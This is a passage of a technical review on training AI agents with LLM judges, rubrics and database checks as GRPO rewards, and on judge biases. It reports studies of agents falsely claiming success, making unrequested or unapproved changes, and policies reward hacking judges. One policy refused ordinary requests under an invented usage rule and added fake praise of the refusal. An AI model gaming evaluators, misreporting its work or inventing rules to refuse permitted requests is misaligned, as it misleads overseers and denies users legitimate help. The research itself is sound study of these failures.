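In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained models this way on medicine and science. Their baseline was a judge that rated each answer directly on a numerical scale. Models trained with the best version of their method scored up to 31 per cent higher than such baselines on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31 per cent gain would raise a score of 0.30 to 0.39.

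HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained with rubrics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but harder to explain this way, because each question has a fixed correct answer. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics especially helped smaller judges and made performance depend less on judge size. Neither result shows whether rubrics are better than ranking, because the baseline judges scored answers directly instead of comparing them with each other.

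In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) used task-specific rubrics to train Qwen2.5-14B as an agent. The 3,000 training tasks came from a dataset belonging to their employer, Scale, which supplies training data. Each task requires the agent to find the right tools among databases, calendars, email clients and other services. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each rubric item as passed or failed, and the reward was the share of essential items that passed.

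On the MCP Atlas benchmark, the pass rate more than doubled, from 7.7 to 17.3 per cent at a threshold of 0.75 and from 15.8 to 31.9 per cent at a threshold of 0.50. At the stricter threshold, the trained model still failed about five tasks in six. It also learned to stop when it had finished, whereas the original model often kept going until it hit the step limit.

Dumitru and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to partial credit. An attempt that completes three of five essential steps gets 0.6, while a pass-or-fail reward would give it 0. Their explanation is plausible for a model this weak. If each attempt independently had a 7.7 per cent chance of passing, 53 per cent of groups of eight would contain no passing attempt, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups with a pass-or-fail reward. The share would probably be higher because the successes would be concentrated on easier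 tasks. But they didn't test a pass-or-fail reward, or any other, for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much partial credit contributed.

Partial credit also rewards attempts that end in a wrong answer. In one sample attempt, the agent had to compare the number of billing tickets in two months and look up customer feedback. It found the billing tickets, searched for the feedback in a set of finance tools, and reported that billing tickets had fallen by 100 per cent, although there were 15 in the second month. Rewarding the useful early steps may help a weak model make progress. Later in training, the same rubric might give too much credit to attempts that appear productive but don't answer the question.

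*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) offers some evidence that training on rubrics can improve more than a model's score on those rubrics. After GRPO training on expert-written rubrics, the open model GLM 4.6 passed 36.76 per cent of held-out tasks, up from 25.37 per cent. It also gained 4.5 per cent on part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark that programs can check. That gain is harder to attribute to learning what a grader rewards, but the paper did not compare the rubrics with a different reward.

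Someone has to write these rubrics, and 3,000 of them would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. A general judge prompt avoids this work, but a hand-written program can avoid it only if one check covers every task.

### Checks on the state of the world

Hand-written checks have clear advantages over a judge where they are possible. They need almost no compute and give the same result each time, and developers can read the code to see exactly what they reward. As with the desktop tasks in *OpenComputer*, a program can also inspect what the agent actually changed, such as a database record.

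ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, is built around such checks. An agent handles business tasks such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund, while a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, programs compare the resulting records with the expected ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, define the verdict on a trajectory as

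$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

where each check $c_i$ is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A single failed check therefore makes the whole verdict 0.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet room. The agent says it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty. This would look like a success from the final message alone. In the test for this task, a program compares the database with the expected result, and a judge checks only whether the agent told the traveller that the preference depends on availability. Only 30 of the benchmark's 507 tasks apply a criterion like this to the final response.

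Failures of this kind are common. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, 12 models failed 79,853 of 121,680 attempts. In 67 per cent of those failures, the agent called a tool that changes records, its last tool call returned no explicit error, and its final message suggested the work was complete. In 43 per cent, the agent made a change nobody asked for.

A judge might catch some of the two-thirds of failures that those three signals missed, because it can read the whole conversation and the company's policy. In one task, policy required a manager's approval before the agent moved a traveller from a suite to a cheaper room, and Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. A judge that knew the policy could have noticed the violation. A judge would have more trouble noticing that a tool had accepted a request but saved the wrong value,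 unless the agent looked the record up again.

Microsoft then used the verdicts as rewards to train Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, with eight attempts per group. To avoid groups with equal rewards, the researchers first ran the untrained model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 tasks that it probably had an 8 to 90 per cent chance of completing. A task with an 8 per cent chance of success would still produce both successes and failures in 49 per cent of groups, compared with 99 per cent for a task with a 50 per cent chance. During training, they also replaced any groups whose attempts all got the same reward.

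None of the training tasks came from the benchmark. After 50 steps, the model's results on the benchmark, with 20 attempts at each of the 507 tasks, had changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model mainly became more consistent at tasks it could already do. That consistency may be worth more to a business than occasionally solving a few new tasks. On the hotel task, the model left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts, although one attempt still failed because of a missing tag.

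This is good evidence that training with database checks can produce a capable agent. Microsoft didn't train the same model with judge rankings, though, so the result doesn't show that database checks work better than a judge. The training tasks also resembled the benchmark in overall design, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of work.

The checks took a lot of preparation. Every task needs starting records, tools and an expected result, and a badly chosen check can penalize good work. For example, Microsoft warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because an agent that looked at the support ticket first might solve the task just as well. OpenEnv's *ThinkingBox*, an adapter for running the benchmark, also avoids counting infrastructure failures as failures by the agent. Without such a rule, a server timeout during training could teach the policy to avoid a good action.

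### Combining a refund check with a judge

A customer-service agent that issues refunds could use both kinds of reward. A program can confirm that the right customer got the right amount and that no other records changed. It can't easily tell whether the agent explained the decision clearly or treated an upset customer well, so a judge scores the conversation from 0 to 1. The simplest combined reward is a sum, as with the budget check on the trip plans:

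$$r_i = w\,c_i + j_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the refund is correct and 0 if it isn't, $j_i$ is the judge's score and $w$ is the weight of the refund check. Another option is to count the judge's score only when the refund is correct, with the reward $c_i(1 + j_i)$. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would give four attempts under each design:

| Attempt | Refund check | Judge's score | $w = 0.2$ | $w = 1$ | Judge counts only if the refund is correct |
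|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct refund, curt | 1 | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| B: correct refund, fairly polite | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| C: wrong refund, very warm | 0 | 0.9 | 1.41 | −0.63 | −0.99 |
| D: wrong refund, friendly | 0 | 0.7 | 0.00 | −1.26 | −0.99 |

With a weight of 0.2, the judge's scores outweigh the hand-written reward, so training most strongly encourages the warm conversation with the wrong refund. Attempt A gets a higher reward than attempt C only if $w$ is greater than 0.6, the difference between their judge scores. Since the judge's scores cannot differ by more than 1, every correct refund gets a higher reward than every wrong one if the weight is above 1.

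Even with a very large weight, the refund check doesn't determine every update. If all four refunds are correct and the judge gives the conversations 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, the refund check cancels out, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $w$ is 1 or 100. Tiny differences in the judge's scores then affect the update as much as a wrong refund did in the earlier group.

This happens more often as the policy improves. Once it gets 95 per cent of refunds right, about 66 per cent of groups of eight will contain only correct refunds, and the judge alone will determine the updates from those groups. The refunds in those groups leave nothing to improve, so this is fine if the judge ranks better conversations higher. If it mostly rewards longer apologies, the agent will learn to write them. Dr. GRPO would limit the problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.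 The advantages in the group with four correct refunds would be at most 0.03, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in the mixed group with $w = 1$.

Counting the judge's score only for correct refunds has the same weakness in groups where every refund is correct. But it prevents a charming conversation from making up for a wrong refund, and it treats attempts C and D alike. It also saves money, because the judge doesn't need to read attempts that failed the check. ThinkingBox is stricter, because a "no" from the judge on a required disclosure reduces the reward to 0. This makes sense for a narrow factual question, but would be risky for a vague one about tone, where the judge's mistakes would often give correct work a reward of 0.

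A judge can also guard against a flaw in another reward. Corbitt trained a model to write Hacker News titles, using a reward model trained on the vote counts of earlier articles. After about 1,200 steps, the policy began giving every article the title "Google lays off 80% of workforce". Corbitt fixed this by adding a judge that checked whether the article supported the title. The weight of such a check also matters. If the false title gained 0.5 from the reward model and lost only 0.3 for being false, training would still favor it.

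## Where judges go wrong

A judge's errors can be random, or they can consistently favour the same thing. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale's production judge gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. In a GRPO group, those scores would become advantages of −1.36, 0.34 and 1.02. The resulting updates would cancel for identical attempts, because they act on the same tokens and the advantages add up to zero, but for equally good attempts with different wording they would change the policy for no reason.

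Random error in a judge's scores does limited harm because it tends to average out. If the error in one score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 100 groups has an error of about 0.02, and over 10,000 groups about 0.002. Judge bias, a systematic tendency to favour a feature other than quality, doesn't average out. If the judge adds 0.05 for a confident tone, the average over 10,000 groups still includes that 0.05.

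Suppose that a judge adds a bonus for length, and that in one group the longer attempts happen to be worse:

| Attempt | True quality | Length bonus | Judge's score | Advantage from true quality | Advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shortest) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| D (longest) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | −1.34 | 1.34 |

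The judge's scores reverse the true order. Their standard deviation is 0.056, against 0.112 for the true qualities, but normalisation removes this difference, so the wrong ranking affects training as strongly as a correct one would.

If the bonuses were half as large, the scores would be 0.80, 0.775, 0.75 and 0.725, and the advantages would be correct. But suppose that later in training the true qualities are 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. The same halved bonuses would then give scores of 0.80, 0.855, 0.91 and 0.965, which reverses the order again. So a bias that makes no difference early in training can decide the rankings later, even though the judge hasn't changed.

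### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an attempt because of its place in the prompt. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it by swapping the order of paired answers. On JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult pairs, Llama-3.3-70B gave the same verdict in both orders for 68.9 per cent of pairs. It was right in both orders for 46.9 per cent of all pairs and wrong in both for 22 per cent. On the easier pairs of RewardBench, it gave the same verdict in both orders 88.5 per cent of the time. Judging both orders, as ArenaRL does, would expose the unstable verdicts but not the consistently wrong ones.

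Results on pairs don't show how strong position bias is when a judge reads eight long trajectories in one prompt. The easiest precaution is to shuffle the group before the call. Any single ranking may still be unfair, but the bias becomes random error because the policy can't influence where an attempt appears. Without shuffling, software that lists attempts in the order they finish will tend to put short ones first, and a judge that favours the top of the list will in effect favour short attempts.

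Judging the group twice, the second time in reverse, also removes some of the bias from each ranking. Every attempt in a group of eight then has an average position of 4.5, so a preference that rises or falls steadily down the list cancels out. A preference for both ends of the list doesn't. Eight calls that rotate the list would put every attempt in every place once. With trajectories of 8,000 tokens, as in the earlier cost estimate, the input per group would be:

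| Method | Judge calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffled call | 1 | 65,000 |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 131,000 |
| Every rotation of the list | 8 | 522,000 |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 | 969,000 |

A random shuffle is probably enough for most training runs, since GRPO averages over many groups. The extra calls to the judge make more sense in an evaluation, where a single ranking may decide which model a developer uses.

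### Length and confident wording

Shuffling doesn't help with length or tone, because the policy controls both. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested these biases on pairs of summaries, with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. In one test they padded a summary with redundant text. In another they made its tone more assertive without changing the facts. They then measured how far the verdicts moved towards the altered summary, in percentage points:

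| How the judge worked | Towards the padded summary | Towards the assertive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict directly | 4 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Reasoned through four criteria first | 9 to 14 | 8 to 14 |
| Collected quotations before scoring | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) made the judges easier to sway, even though one of them was conciseness. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give an assertive tone too much credit under criteria such as fluency. A rubric can therefore make a judge more consistent, as Feng and colleagues found, without making it less biased.

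The method that worked best, Proof-Before-Preference, splits the judgment into three steps. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the text that supports them, and can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and finally adds up the scores. Judges using this method declared ties for 82 to 94 per cent of near-equivalent pairs, while direct judges almost never did, and this may account for some of the improvement. In GRPO, ties between equally good attempts are harmless, but it's unclear whether the method would also tie attempts that really differ. The results also have no confidence intervals, and larger judges may behave differently.

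*BabelJudge* (2026) defines trajectory-length bias as a judge's preference for the longer trajectory whether or not its extra steps add anything. Its test adds useless steps to a good trajectory and counts how often the judge prefers the padded version to the original. A developer can run the same check on a few groups from training. This seems safer than penalising every long attempt, because extra steps may be useful, such as checking opening hours when planning a trip. SERL's length correction, for example, reduces the credit for a longer winner even when the extra text is useful.

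### The judge's own style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by its own model family or in a similar style. In a GRPO group, a preference for the family mostly cancels out, because the same policy wrote every attempt and each one gets the same bonus. Style can still vary within the group, so a judge that favours short paragraphs with headings will give a higher rank to attempts that use them. Family preference matters more when a judge compares different models, for example to decide whether training has worked.

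Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's favourite may really be better. In Tapwal and colleagues' early trials, judges often preferred summaries by language models to ones that older software had assembled from the source's own sentences, but often with good reason. The researchers therefore took two paraphrases by the same model and labelled one as a language model's work and the other as the older software's. When the judge gave a direct verdict, the labels at first seemed to matter a great deal, because all the shifts in verdicts went the way the labels suggested. But after the researchers swapped the labels, almost none of the shifts followed them, although a simple preference for one label should have worked both ways.

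Changing the label can't reveal a preference in style, because the judge sees the style whatever the label is. A more direct test would be to have judges from two model families score the same groups of attempts and check whether each judge favours the attempts closest to its own writing. Using a judge from a different family than the policy is a sensible precaution, but it mainly changes which style the judge rewards.

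### Claimed and real outcomes

The judge reads a transcript, much of which the agent wrote. An airline agent may tell a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 customer-service conversations by models from eight families, using records from the benchmark tau2-bench. The agents failed 1,730 times. They claimed success in 45 per cent of the failures on airline tasks and 47 per cent on retail tasks, but only 3 per cent on telecom tasks. The telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the device's state independently.

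Advani then had five models judge 295 of these conversations one at a time. Their AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen real success as more likely to be genuine than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any of the five prompts, even with the full task specification. Confident closing phrases added 0.27 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the judges' ratings of how likely the agent was to have finished, whether or not it had. Neither removing the closing message nor using a checklist solved the problem.

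In another benchmark, AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to apps, with no closing message to mislead them. They still did little better than chance at telling false successes from honest admissions of failure, with a best AUROC of 0.54. They mistook long, complex sequences of calls for success, which looks like trajectory-length bias. Some agents had only read data. One prompt told the judges that such a sequence can't complete a task that requires a change, but this didn't help much either.

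The transcripts did contain useful clues. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on unseen customer-service tasks, and one based on the sequence of calls reached 0.95 on AppWorld. These classifiers learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, which gave them an advantage over the judges. The judges also included older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Even so, the result suggests that judges give too much weight to what the agent says and too little to what it does.

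Newer agents still make false claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false claims of completion, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found. The paper notes that such a claim conflicts with the agent's own tool records. A judge that reads those records can notice that the agent never called the refund tool. ArenaRL's judge, which doesn't see the tools' replies, would still miss a refund that the tool rejected.

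### Accuracy on agent trajectories

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 attempts at tasks on websites, then tested 12 judges on one trajectory at a time. The best judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 per cent, so about three in ten of the attempts it marked as successful had failed. In one case, the user wanted the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the cereal but stopped before buying it, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge agreed.

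The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had higher precision, 83.8 per cent, but recognised only 55.9 per cent of the successful attempts, while GPT-4o recognised 83.1 per cent. For example, one check accepted only the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

Judges have improved since then. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of judging with five models on 931 attempts to use phone apps. Accuracy ranged from 76 to 91 per cent and was highest for Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and a sample of screenshots. Two human annotators agreed 88.4 per cent of the time before discussing their disagreements, so some of the judges' errors are probably on unclear cases.

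The study also used some of these judges as the reward for GRPO. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent four times, changing only the source of the reward:

| Source of reward | Accuracy of reward | Best success rate, easy tasks | Success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
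| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents, but the comparison favours the rule-based checker because the evaluation also used a checker. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate as judges but made different mistakes. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7 per cent and Qwen 80.2 per cent, which suggests that rewarding failed attempts does more damage than missing successful ones. The evidence for this is weak, since the agents trained on their rewards tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

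A judge that is equally lenient towards every attempt would have low precision on these tests, but its leniency would cancel out within a GRPO group. The effect of crediting false claims doesn't cancel out, because some attempts contain them and others report failure. Overall accuracy can also hide a specific weakness, since a judge may reliably catch one kind of error and miss another. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) lists four ways a tool-use plan can fail: the choice of tools, their parameters, the order of the steps, and whether the plan covers the whole request.

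Some mistakes come from what the developer lets the judge see. At Scale, a judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5. The software that prepared the judge's input had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge still marked the criteria about the charts as met, but noted that it couldn't verify them. When Shi and colleagues added a model that could read the charts, the memo's score rose to 0.98. The new set-up also caught an error in another memo, where a chart showed a loss as a gain.

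Programs can miss errors just as easily as judges can. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 checks, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. They then changed the most important number in the documents for 38 tasks. All 38 documents still passed. The score stayed at 1 in 25 cases and fell by at most 10.7 per cent in the others. Changing the most important fact in a good trajectory and seeing whether the score drops would be a good way to test a judge too.

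### Judges that look for evidence

If judges believe agents too easily, developers can make them check. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which works in several steps:

1. It writes a rubric from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria.
2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones.
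3. It scores the attempt from the agent's actions, then again with the screenshots. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the screenshot counts.
4. It looks separately for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The Universal Verifier accepted between 1 and 8 per cent of failed attempts, compared with at least 22 per cent for the earlier WebJudge and at least 45 per cent for WebVoyager's judge. Part of the gap may come from the underlying models, because the Universal Verifier uses GPT-5.2 and the others were designed around o4-mini and GPT-4o. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with humans during development.

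Screenshots show only what appeared on the agent's screen. ProRe, a 2025 reward system that Wang and colleagues describe, has the judge interact with the environment to collect more evidence. In the airline refund example, such a judge could open the customer's account and look for the payment. The developer must keep a separate copy of the environment for each attempt until the judge has finished, and make sure that the judge's actions don't change anything.

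SmartSnap has the agent collect evidence that it completed the task. Judging should then take less compute, since the judge can read a few pieces of evidence instead of a long transcript. But the agent chooses what to show, and it could present a screenshot of a correct booking that it later cancelled by mistake. The judge would still need a way to confirm that the evidence describes the final state.

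For research reports and trip plans, the missing evidence is often outside the transcript. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, gave judges tools to look up facts before choosing between two long answers. The researchers created each pair by having a model answer the same question with and without a source document, and counted the answer written with the document as the better one. The table shows how often four general models chose that answer, averaged over encyclopedic, scientific and medical questions:

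| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |

Tools helped every judge slightly. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the better answer 33 per cent of the time without tools and 34 per cent with them, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Unless many of its replies contained no valid verdict, it systematically favoured the answer written without the source. A majority vote over repeated judgments would make such a judge less accurate, because it would remove the random errors that sometimes led to the right answer.

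Training made a much larger difference. After Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use the tools and judge the answers, it reached 91.3 per cent. Another judge trained on the same data without tools reached 68 per cent, so the tools seem to have contributed a lot. But the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, and the model may have learned to recognise answers written with a document. On two public benchmarks built differently, it averaged 78.5 per cent, barely above the best competing judge's 78.1 per cent. Many of the answers in those benchmarks are short, though, so there may be less for a search to find.

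### Explanations

The explanations that RULER logs can point to real errors, such as a missed budget, but they may leave out what decided the verdict. When Tapwal and colleagues padded a summary, between 30 and 55 per cent of the direct judges' explanations contained language that matched the change, such as praise for detail. A developer who read that one plan was "more detailed" couldn't tell whether it contained more useful information or just more words.

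The explanations also changed when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues gave judges the same two summaries with and without labels and compared the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This seems too high for the measure they define, on which anything above 0.5 would mean the two explanations point in opposite directions. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. Some rewording is normal whenever a prompt changes, so this result alone doesn't prove that the explanations are false.

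In another test, judges compared nearly equivalent summaries with misleading labels. After the researchers revealed the correct labels, direct judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, although the summaries were the same. With Proof-Before-Preference, they did so in 5 to 22 per cent. Judges would presumably change their verdicts less often when one summary was clearly better, but attempts late in training are often nearly equivalent too.

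A judge's explanation can omit something that affected the ranking, even when the judge writes it before the score, as RULER's does. A developer who suspects a bias can learn more by editing a trajectory and having the judge rank the group again than by reading the logged explanations. If the winner drops to third place when the developer deletes its confident last sentence, that sentence affected the ranking, even if the explanation didn't mention it.

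### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to combine several judges. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is right 80 per cent of the time. For scores, suppose that each of $k$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is then

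$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges reduces the variance by a third, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

Different prompts for the same model make a poor panel of judges because they tend to misjudge the same attempts. Wang and colleagues counted the attempts at phone tasks that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. They found 48 with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If the methods had erred independently at their measured rates, there would have been about 3 and 4.

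Requiring both GPT-5-mini and Qwen to accept an attempt would have removed only one of GPT-5-mini's 18 wrong acceptances, because Qwen also wrongly accepted the other 17. The two models had only 22 errors in common overall. GPT-5-mini's errors were mostly successful attempts that it rejected, while Qwen's were nearly all failed attempts that it accepted. Wang and colleagues consider the 22 shared cases ambiguous. Some may instead reflect a weakness common to both models, which sometimes accepted a screen that looked right without checking the answer on it.

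Letting judges discuss a case can help if one of them notices something the others missed. *JudgePanel* gives the example of a question about how long 20 shirts take to dry if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers were 16 hours, and one of three judges pointed out that shirts dry at the same time. Qian and colleagues used such discussions to train a single 14-billion-parameter model, which then judged 74.5 per cent of JudgeBench pairs correctly, compared with 63.1 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. That score doesn't show that the panel itself was reliable, because the researchers kept only discussions that ended in the correct verdict. They started with about 20,000 pairs and kept 8,500, so the panel apparently disagreed with the human label on more than half of them. They also penalised the model for discussions that turned a correct majority into a wrong verdict.

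A panel of judges is most useful when its members have different information. Three judges that read the same false claim about a refund may all believe it, but a single query to the payment database would show that it is false.

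## How a policy learns to exploit its judge

If a judge accepts a false claim about a refund, the error produces one wrong verdict in an evaluation, but in training it raises the reward of every attempt that makes such a claim, so the policy learns to make these claims more often. This is an example of judge reward hacking, in which the policy learns behaviour that raises the judge's score without improving the work.

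A developer can measure a judge's bias before training begins, whereas reward hacking is a change in the policy during training. It happens only if the policy produces something that the bias favours and training then reinforces it, so a judge can have a bias that the policy never exploits.

### From bias to hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

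$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality, $B$ is what the judge's biases add and $\epsilon$ is random noise. In their definition, hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training while average true quality stays the same or falls. A policy that pads its answers while also getting slightly better wouldn't count, although part of its reward would still come from the padding.

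In one experiment, researchers gave a judge chosen biases to watch hacking develop. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge based on the same model added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of its own quality or a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following and health questions, using one bias at a time. In six of the eight combinations of bias and question type, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

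Hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the feature was more common in good answers early in training, probably because training reinforced the feature along with whatever made those answers good. Similarly, if careful trip plans tend to be long, rewarding care could also make plans longer, and a judge with a length bias could then start to reward length that adds nothing.

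Training with a bonus for self-praise can leave the model worse than it was before training. On health questions, it lowered the model's benchmark score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4.

Developers don't normally have a version of the judge without the bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge always scores 0.1 higher, the gap is a fixed bias, not a sign of hacking. If the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.4, the policy has probably learned to do something that only the training judge scores highly.

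Maths problems allow a more direct check because their correct answers are known. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge read one solution at a time, without the correct answer, and voted eight times on whether it was right. The reward was the share of favourable votes. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's votes reached 77 per cent. In one attempt late in training, the policy took an unsound shortcut and repeatedly stressed how clear and correct its solution was, and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

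Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. With correct answers as the reward, the policy did much better on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller when the judge gave the reward. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving maths problems, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on many questions while each problem needs its own maths. If so, the policy could learn habits from a few tasks on which the judge is easy to fool and apply them to the rest.

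### A policy that fooled the gold-standard judge

A second judge can't reveal hacking if the same trick works on both. Liu, Yu and colleagues found a case of this when they compared non-reasoning judges, which give a score immediately, with reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold-standard judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. They first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, then trained them further with GRPO to match the scores.

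The main experiments used pointwise scoring. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO on general requests for up to 1,200 steps, with the small judges' scores as the reward. The training judge and the gold-standard judge then graded the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

Most policies eventually got the top score, or close to it, from their training judge. But by the end of training, the gold-standard judge gave low scores to the policies trained with non-reasoning judges. Larger judges only delayed this decline, and a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges got high scores from the gold-standard judge too.

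The small judges' agreement with the gold-standard judge would not have predicted this. The table gives it as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 100 means perfect agreement:

| Training judge | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Gold-standard judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, without learning the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
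| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High |

When the researchers read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found that it got its high scores by reward hacking, which the scores alone had not revealed. The policy refused ordinary requests and invented a usage rule that forbade them. It also made the answer appear to end early, then added what looked like an outside assessment praising the refusal. When a user asked for an essay about personal habits, the gold-standard judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal the top score.

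The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. The judge already had instructions to give very poor marks to answers designed to get a high score, and more specific warnings didn't help.

The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent and just behind o3 at 92.4 per cent. It scored only 39.1 per cent on the benchmark's harder, more technical requests. The two policies based on Qwen models did worse. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show whether the trick would work on another developer's model.

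The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges prevent hacking. More likely, the small reasoning judges learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that could fool them could also fool the gold-standard judge. Policies trained with the other judges learned tricks that didn't fool the gold-standard judge. A developer who looked only for a growing gap between the two judges' scores would have missed the hacking that fooled both.

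### The same study with pairwise comparisons

In a separate, smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with pairwise comparisons. An 8B judge compared every pair of answers in a GRPO group, and each answer's reward was its win rate. Pairwise training took about six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware.

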